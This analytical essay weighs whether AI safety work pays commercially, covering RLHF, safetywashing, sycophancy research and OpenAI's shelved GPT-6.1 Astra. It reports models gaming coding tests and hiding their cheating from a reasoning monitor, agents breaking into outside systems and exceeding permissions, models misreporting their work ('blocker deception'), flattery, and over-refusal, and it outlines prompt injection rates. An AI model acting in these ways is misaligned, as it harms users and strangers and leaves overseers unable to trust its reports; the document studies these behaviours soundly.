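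The team had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, so InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. Training had made it more obedient, which removed a hazard that annoyed paying customers but did little to protect anyone a customer wanted to hurt. In the payoff model, the hazard it removed is much more like an assistant that ignores instructions than a hazard that falls on outsiders.

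The repair also took little computing. The reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does a million billion calculations a second for a day.) These figures don't include the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks their customers brought, OpenAI would get more for its money by investing in alignment than by training larger models. The training did make the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating from French. The researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*, and recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning.

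### Did ChatGPT need reinforcement learning?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka thought that RLHF was roughly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He had been arguing for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and many of the people he argued with had disagreed.

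Habryka was objecting to a post in which Christiano defended his own work and wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody else would eventually have developed RLHF if OpenAI's safety researchers hadn't.

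Two models that OpenAI sold offer a partial test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's list of models, reposted in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the two as having "similar capabilities". Christiano said comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the data. OpenAI's descriptions of its models confused even specialists. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a discussion thread from 2025, accuses the company of misleading people about which models it had trained with RLHF. One reply says OpenAI didn't explicitly lie but could easily have misled people who weren't reading its documentation very carefully.

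The earlier model did use human feedback. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by contractors and on its own models' answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. So the two men disagreed mainly about the last step, reinforcement learning, and Christiano was not claiming that a company could sell an assistant without asking people which answers were good. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes a similar method, in which a reward model picks the best answers and the developer trains on those.

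InstructGPT provides evidence for Habryka on this point. The contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to the one trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, which makes it hard to say that imitation works nearly as well. But a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answer is, and customers could prefer one model's answers that often and still be unwilling to pay more for it.

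The InstructGPT study also supports Christiano's claim that others would have reached the same result. Other researchers had already trained models to follow instructions using public collections of language tasks, and OpenAI's team trained versions of GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of these versions in almost 80% of comparisons. The team thought this was partly because the public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark automatically, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. If so, some of InstructGPT's commercial value came from OpenAI's knowledge of its customers, not from safety research.

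Habryka thought he had better evidence in Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The pseudonymous blogger Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If Gwern was right, Habryka argued, the best substitute for RLHF had produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable, while ChatGPT had withstood months of attempts to provoke it. This argument is stronger than the comparison of the two davinci models, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries more about its worst answers than its average ones. Someone else in the discussion suggested that RLHF makes little difference to the quality of good answers and more difference to how often a model gives bad ones.

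But Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly even by the standards of supervised training. Sydney could also search the web, and people tried to plant pages that would change its behaviour. Habryka's argument also works only if Gwern guessed right about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

### How much faster?

Their disagreement over the $10 billion was smaller than it looked. Christiano had thought the figure absurd, but Habryka was counting everything that companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised that total by 2 to 5%.

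They then estimated how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Christiano guessed that it would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go to research aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later.

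Nobody can check these guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Both sides also left out some effects. Christiano said that the first team to apply RLHF to language models had to build a lot of infrastructure, and some of it may have helped OpenAI with later work unrelated to safety.

By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all using RLHF. This is only weak evidence for Christiano's prediction that others would adopt it, because by then they had all seen ChatGPT succeed. Christiano's best candidate for someone who would have built RLHF anyway was John Schulman. Schulman led the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, writing for UC Berkeley. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up the industry.

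Developers have also replaced the InstructGPT method with others, as *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes. By 2024, developers of open models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 were using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that simpler substitutes would achieve much of what RLHF does. But closed developers were using many stages of RLHF, which suggests they thought it was worth the extra effort.

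In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, large-scale reinforcement learning became central to training. Much of this newer training uses rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. It draws less on the idea of learning what people want, and companies would have had commercial reasons to try it even if safety researchers had never trained systems on human comparisons.

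Developers could probably have sold assistants without reinforcement learning, though the assistants would have been less pleasant to use and more likely to embarrass the company. They are much less likely to have managed it without any training on what people wanted. This is enough to support the shared-interest view, which needs only one important case in which safety research also gave customers what they wanted. The acceleration view depends more on whether RLHF came much sooner because safety researchers worked on it, and the evidence for that is weak.

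### Which safety tests improve as models get more capable

Christiano warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. A company can also mislabel its progress, perhaps deliberately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in capability as improvements in safety, and tries to measure how easily this could happen. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco.

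They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models. This combination, which they call the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large French model, to −7.56 for a tiny model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

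Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety test, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore marks a hazard that tends to get worse as models become more capable.

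| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Not repeating popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people like | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Giving answers that people like | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Not favouring stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting tricks that get round a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
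| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP | −81% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they studied were closely tied to capability. A developer that trains a larger model can therefore usually report better scores on many safety tests without doing any safety research. For example, in one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, the question supplies the answer, so a model mostly needs reading comprehension. BBQ includes that part only as a comparison, and Ren and colleagues found that it had a 77% correlation with capability. They say that Google DeepMind and others have nevertheless cited it as a safety result. They also criticize researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and the habit of counting anything a safety team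 publishes as safety research.

How closely a measure correlates with accuracy can depend more on the choice of measure than on the subject. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she says there is a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models, because it depends on how often a model is right as well as on its calibration. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20%.

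RLHF gave people more of what they liked without the usual increase in model size. The small InstructGPT model had the same architecture as the smallest GPT-3, yet people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Across models, the tests of whether people like a model's answers, which are the closest to what RLHF trains for, were among those that rose with capability, and Ren and colleagues conclude that aligning models with human preferences is "highly liable" to be used for safetywashing. A comparison across models doesn't show what happens when a developer applies a method to one model. But the correlation does mean that outsiders cannot use a chatbot's popularity to tell whether its developer has worked on alignment or simply bought more computers.

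There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. With only 26 models, a correlation of around 30% in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the results for stereotypes and jailbreaks are weak evidence of any relationship. Chatbot Arena's 62% is slightly lower than the average among the ordinary ability tests, which makes it less striking than Ren and colleagues suggest. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, had an interest in the result because he helped create some of the tests that came out well, including WMDP, though he also helped create ETHICS, which came out badly. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those on sale now. Correlations can also change when developers adopt a new method, so Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements. For example, if every developer of large models started training them to resist jailbreaks, resistance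 would begin to rise with capability.

The negative correlations are better evidence of which hazards commercial competition will and won't reduce. The 88% figure for biological weapons follows almost automatically from the test's design, because WMDP measures knowledge and a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. Still, a developer competing to sell the most capable model will make this hazard worse unless it deliberately works to reduce it, whereas making a model more capable often corrects popular misconceptions without separate work.

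### Later safety methods that customers wanted

After RLHF, another safety method, constitutional AI, also ended up in a product. Anthropic published it in December 2022, and it replaces some of the human judgements with written principles. The model writes an answer, criticises it according to one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Then an AI model, instead of a contractor, judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, as in RLHF. Anthropic still relied on people to judge how helpful the answers were.

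Anthropic reported that, at a given level of helpfulness, the method produced a less harmful assistant than training on human judgements alone. It also reported fewer evasive replies, because the assistant learned to explain its objections instead of just declining. Anthropic later used the method in Claude. The method has clear commercial appeal, since AI judgements cost less than contractors and customers dislike vague refusals, but the company has published no comparison of how well Claude would have sold without it. Ren and colleagues might also question how much of this kind of work is safety research. They regard *scalable oversight*, supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge, as largely capability research under another name, and they found that the tests researchers use for it correlate with capability at 78% and 89%.

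The case for customer demand is clearer when assistants begin to act for their users. If you ask an assistant to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page might tell it to send your emails to a stranger, an attack called *prompt injection*. In August 2025 Anthropic tested a version of Claude that could operate a web browser against 123 such attacks. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic initially offered the product to only 1,000 subscribers, partly because of this risk. These are the company's own figures from tests it designed, but companies don't usually advertise their products' remaining weaknesses unless they think customers will ask about them.

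Prompt injections and jailbreaks both get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, but an injection harms the customer, while a jailbreak usually comes from the customer and harms somebody else. The selection view therefore predicts that developers will spend more readily on stopping injections. Much of that technical work could also help stop jailbreaks, which would give outsiders some protection that nobody had paid for on their behalf.

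Detecting models that game their tests is the closest of these methods to the worries of 2017. A programmer who asks an AI system to make software pass its tests may get code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Programmers hate this, so Anthropic made the improvement a selling point when it launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, announcing that they were 65% less likely than an earlier model to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them.

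OpenAI published a less comfortable result in March 2025. Its researchers used one AI model to read another's written reasoning, and often caught the second model planning to cheat on programming tasks. When they trained that model to avoid such thoughts, it still cheated a good deal but stopped writing about it. A developer that wanted only to satisfy customers might not notice for some time that the model was still cheating, because the visible signs would be gone.

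## AI hazards that come from what customers like

A programmer who finds out that her AI assistant cheats on its tests will complain, which gives the AI's developer a reason to stop the cheating. People whose chatbot flatters them complain much less, because many of them like it. Whether customers will reward a fix depends largely on whom the problem harms and whether that person notices.

| Hazard | Examples | How the buyer takes a repair | Closest tobacco case |
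| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults that annoy the buyer | Invented facts, ignored instructions | Pays more | A stale cigarette |
| Faults that please the buyer | Flattery, emotional dependence | May go elsewhere | Nicotine |
| Harm to outsiders | Help with a weapon, AI agents that break into strangers' systems | Rarely notices, unless the repair gets in the way | Second-hand smoke |

AI hazards clearly differ from those of tobacco only when they come from faults that annoy the buyer. Cigarette makers would gladly fix stale cigarettes, but staleness doesn't kill smokers. With AI, some faults that annoy the buyer are also dangerous. An assistant that ignores instructions is a nuisance when it writes emails and a serious hazard when it can move money, and the same retraining may help with both.

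OpenAI advertises this sort of repair. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, calls Astra the company's most aligned model and tells customers that they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test and ran the older model without the safeguards that customers get, so the gap probably overstates the difference customers will notice. Still, a company is unlikely to publish such a figure beside its mathematics scores unless it expects buyers to care.

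The same fault can annoy one buyer and please another. Flattery may please a lonely man who pays for his own subscription, but an employer who pays for it loses money when the assistant praises a faulty budget. Invented facts annoy only the buyers who catch them, and a false report that the work is finished pleases customers until someone checks. So if a model gets better at hiding its failures, customers may become happier with a fault that they would have paid to fix if they had noticed it.

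### How training on approval produces flattery

RLHF trains an assistant towards answers people prefer. If people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good blunt one 60% of the time, the reward model will score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41.

That is a mild preference, but training can turn it into a strong habit. InstructGPT's training penalizes a model for straying from the earlier model, by β ln(p/p₀). The model with the highest average reward under that penalty has odds of giving the agreeable answer that are e^(0.41/β) times what they were before. If β is 0.1 (an invented value), the factor is about 58, and a model that flattered one user in ten before training (odds of 1 to 9) would flatter almost nine in ten afterward. Nobody who compared the answers asked for that much flattery, and 40% of their choices were for the less agreeable answer.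 If β is 0.5, the share would rise only to two in ten.

Real training stops short of this ideal, and developers use other signals besides approval. But the example explains why asking people what they like can produce more of it than they would have chosen. Timing makes this worse, because people who judge an answer straight away can tell whether it is pleasant but may not see the results of taking its advice for weeks.

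### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of how ChatGPT became sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days of the event and attributed the problem to "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is longer, followed on 2 May and explained what the company had changed.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

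OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes made at the same time, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

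Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Say the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

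OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results of its standard behaviour tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

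No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance. Hazard research inside a company evidently doesn't always reach the people who decide on a launch. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so OpenAI had a stricter check on harm to strangers than on a fault that pleased its own users. This doesn't fit a simple version of the selection view, which would expect a developer to protect its customers before strangers.

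The figures supported a launch, but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

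A company that followed only its A/B test would have kept the update. But users' opinion was less clear than the test suggested. OpenAI also drew on user feedback when it decided to withdraw the model, and the update had become a public embarrassment. People seem to like flattery until they notice it. A developer guided by approval may therefore remove the flattery that people laugh at and keep the kind that feels like good judgement.

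OpenAI could also easily go back to the earlier version, which it still had. Cigarette makers had no harmless earlier cigarette to bring back. But there is good evidence that OpenAI's earlier version had the same fault in a milder form, which makes the comparison less flattering to OpenAI.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from before the notorious update. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the person had done 47%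 more often than human advisers did.

The team then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The table shows how much flattery changed people's average ratings.

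| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they thought themselves in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

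These figures support the claim that developers have little reason to remove flattery, but they have limits. In the real-quarrel experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13% is therefore the gap between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that condemns them. A developer that removed flattery would presumably aim for something in between and might lose fewer people. Participants also only rated their willingness to come back, and a 13% higher rating doesn't mean 13% more visits.

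*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in Science, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports much the same pattern. Dan Jurafsky, its senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't know that this makes them more self-centred (Stanford University, 2026). Participants in the 2025 experiments were about as likely to call the flattering AI objective or fair as the other one, so knowing about flattery in general doesn't seem to help much in a particular conversation.

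In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They tested a flattering chatbot against a neutral one that gave several points of view without taking sides and a third that challenged the user. In one of their five experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

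So a developer that removes flattery would lose some customers, but far from all of them, since more than 45% of people chose something else for free. The experiment didn't test what people would pay, or which chatbot they would want after a chatbot had given them bad advice.

The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three chatbots, and a control group used none. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. They were less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, so the average person in the flattered group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The flattered group didn't spend less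 time with other people.

The effect is small, but it came from a chatbot with no memory between conversations. Commercial products often remember their users, and OpenAI has said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The result also resembles nicotine in one respect that matters to a company, because the flattering chatbot made people feel better after each session but gave them no lasting benefit, such as more humility or a stronger sense that other people understood them.

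One of OpenAI's remedies may bring the flattery back. After April 2025, the company said that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. That respects users' wishes, but if most of them choose the personality that agrees with them, the company can say that it sold them what they asked for, much as cigarette companies said about smokers.

### Companions

Emotional dependence is harder to study because researchers can't ethically make people fall in love with a chatbot, so they have to rely on people who already have. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations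 also continued longer after a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

These figures suggest that if a developer measured success by time spent, a chatbot would score better by courting its users and lying about itself. But the figures are correlations. Although the analysis controlled for each message's position in the conversation, a person who is already attached will both write romantic messages and keep talking, whatever the chatbot does.

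*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that engagement with social chatbots tended to reinforce itself. It also concluded that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. In the three-week experiment, by contrast, flattered people saw others as much as before. The results most likely differ because the two studies looked at different people. Someone who seeks out a companion may already be withdrawing from friends, and three weeks of assigned conversations about habits and careers may be too short and too mild to make people withdraw.

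*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The suits accuse the company of designing the chatbots to be addictive and of encouraging teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to harm themselves. According to the paper, Meta nevertheless went on to allow its own chatbots more explicit romantic role-play. Meta evidently saw demand, though we can't tell from this how much money it expected to make.

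The direct test would compare use and revenue before and after a developer removed flattery or romance. OpenAI was well placed to do this in April 2025, but neither of its accounts gives figures for visits or subscriptions. The experiments suggest that the payoff model is right to treat removing flattery as a loss, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the loss should be 30, as the model assumes.

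The experiments may have changed the developer's best choice. In the payoff model, a company does best never to look for flattery, which costs it 10. Cheng and colleagues have now tested for flattery and named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company that leaves it in place can no longer claim ignorance. That company faces all of the extra liability A as well as the ordinary loss H, a total of 50, while removing the flattery silently costs 35. On these numbers, outside research is enough to make a company repair a hazard it would rather not know about. The conclusion depends on courts treating flattery as a harm that developers must pay for, and Stan's count of more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026 suggests that H and A may both be rising.

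### What it costs customers to protect strangers

When an AI product harms people other than the customer, the customer gets no benefit from a fix and may be worse off for it. The most familiar drawback is needless refusal. Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter refuses many more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

Suppose people ask an assistant a million questions about chemistry, and 100 of the questions come from someone who wants to hurt people. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of the others will refuse 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 innocent ones. The innocent customers see only a worse product. A better method that stops just as many dangerous questions but only 0.1% of the innocent ones would wrongly refuse about 1,000.

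Developers can also apply the strict filter only to certain users. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse more widely with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If flagged users sent 10,000 of the million questions, including 60 of the 100 dangerous ones, applying the strict filter only to them would refuse 59 dangerous questions and about 100 innocent ones. That is much better for customers, but 40 dangerous questions would face only the ordinary filter, and the company would have to watch its users closely enough to know whom to flag.

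Safety training may also make a model worse at its work, an effect called the alignment tax, which OpenAI saw with InstructGPT. People who say this effect is shrinking often have cases like Astra in mind. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and never exceeded its permissions in the company's test. These results show that a model can improve in both capability and safety at once, but they don't rule out that safety training lowered Astra's math score, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have scored without that training.

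The gains don't always last, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor, in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse after finding that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. If the adjustment meant refusing more, the models also turned away some customers with innocent questions. This kind of protection needs maintenance and may have to be adjusted again for each new model.

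Delay is another drawback, and an easier one to observe. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first Astra came out some weeks late, partly because the company paused its work after the Hugging Face break-in and partly because it took extra time on safety.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools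 and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both faults make the product less valuable to a careful buyer, who doesn't want an assistant that orders flights before asking about the dates and then claims it asked first. If these faults only annoyed customers, the shared-interest view would easily explain the decision, because the company would be protecting its sales.

Some faults come with behavior that customers like. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task meets some resistance. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. A model that looks for another way in when it is denied access will finish more of its customers' jobs, but some of the systems it tries to enter will belong to other people,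 and it may break into them.

Hypothetical figures can illustrate what OpenAI had to weigh. Suppose the better model would have earned an extra 10 a week for the roughly six weeks until a replacement was ready, or 60 in total, and a serious incident would have cost the company 1,000. Shelving the model would make financial sense if the chance of such an incident were above 6%. If nine-tenths of that harm instead fell on uncompensated strangers, the company would count only 100, and the chance would have to exceed 60%. OpenAI has published neither its estimate of the risk nor the sales it gave up, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to its own calculation.

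The decision came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and, to a lesser extent, into websites of the Australian government and the United Nations. By then OpenAI had publicly called on the industry to slow down, and another incident, caused by a model it had found unreliable in its own tests, would have been very expensive. The decision therefore fits the selection view as well, but it still has some value as evidence. Plenty of companies have gone ahead with a launch after a public embarrassment, while OpenAI gave up a finished product that did some things better than anything it was selling.

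OpenAI also did not face the admission problem that worried Liggett's managers. It was holding back a less safe model while selling a safer one, so its announcement reflected rather well on the product customers could buy. A harder test would be a fault that a developer found in all its models at once, with no earlier version to fall back on and no successor nearly ready.

Scrapping GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI by about six weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and that OpenAI claimed it followed users' directions more closely and beat its rival Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the first Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles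 it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". One of the two faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 was also a lack of candour about its work. OpenAI may have judged the problem much milder in GPT-6.2, but it was willing to sell a model that was worse than the first Astra in this respect.

Keeping a model off the market doesn't protect everybody. Many of the publicly known break-ins involved models that OpenAI used internally and never meant to sell. No customer would have noticed those faults, and they could harm strangers before any product existed. In response, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Customers had no reason to pay for that repair, and the company made it only after the break-ins had become public.

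## Which hazards AI developers pay to study

AI developers don't publish a budget for each hazard, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what they study when no break-in has just made the news. Outsiders have mostly counted papers instead. If the selection view is right, most of those papers should concern hazards that customers reward developers for fixing.

### Eighty papers from three companies

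In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. (This is Oliver Guest, not Olivia Guest, the critic who compares AI companies with cigarette makers.) They looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large accidents or to help with large-scale misuse. They took papers from the companies' websites and from a public archive, where they searched titles for safety terms and kept papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They assigned each paper one topic.

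A count misses work that companies keep private, so they also asked what a company would gain from working on each topic. They considered the company's reputation with customers and recruits, the rules it has to meet or would like to avoid, and whether the research makes its products more useful. The table summarises their judgements, which they gave in words rather than scores.

| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
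| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better training on human feedback | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Large |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Weak with customers, but attracts recruits | Prepares for rules on explaining decisions, or hastens them | Indirect |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Avoids public failures | Needed for cars, surgery and the like | Opens riskier markets |
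| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 9 (11%) | Good if the model passes | Strong, since governments ask for tests | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Small for now | Hard to regulate | May reduce it |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Good | Unlikely soon | Large |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's way of building AI) | 2 (3%) | Small | Small for now | None soon |
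| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Good | Helps with privacy law | Small |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 (1%) | May alarm people | May bring rules and lawsuits | Small |
| Interactions among many AI systems | 0 | Hard to say who is to blame | Hard to write rules | Grows as agents spread |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Mostly among experts | None known | Allows more uses |

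The top of the table and parts of the bottom fit the selection view. Training on human feedback helps in every column, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer forms that pay off soon, such as RLHF, to speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Power-seeking means gathering money, access or other resources as a step towards some goal. A method that discouraged it might also discourage the planning and persistence an assistant needs to manage a supply chain, so using the method could reduce sales, as removing flattery would.

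Honesty research doesn't fit this pattern. Customers would pay for an assistant that reports truthfully on its own work, yet the three companies published only three papers on it in two and a half years. Perhaps the methods were immature, or perhaps the companies did the research and kept it private because it was valuable. The number of papers can't show which explanation is right. The ratings can't either, because they are reasoned guesses about motives by the people who counted the papers. The selection view rests on the same kind of reasoning.

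By this rough count, little of this work was hazard research. Of the 80 papers, 10 are on safety evaluations or deliberately misaligned models, the topics most plainly concerned with finding out what models do. Including everything on power-seeking would make it 13. Much of the rest is mitigation or, like interpretability, a tool that could be used for either hazard research or mitigation. But the count understates hazard research by an unknown amount, because it leaves out system cards, the long reports that companies issue with new models and that now contain many of their test results.

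A high count is not always a good sign, either. A company that writes its own safety tests can make them easy to pass, and an outside firm it pays to write them may do the same in order to be hired again. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and charities fund safety evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them. This is an exception to the rule that charities should avoid funding what companies would pay for anyway, because it matters to the public who does the testing.

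### The papers the count missed

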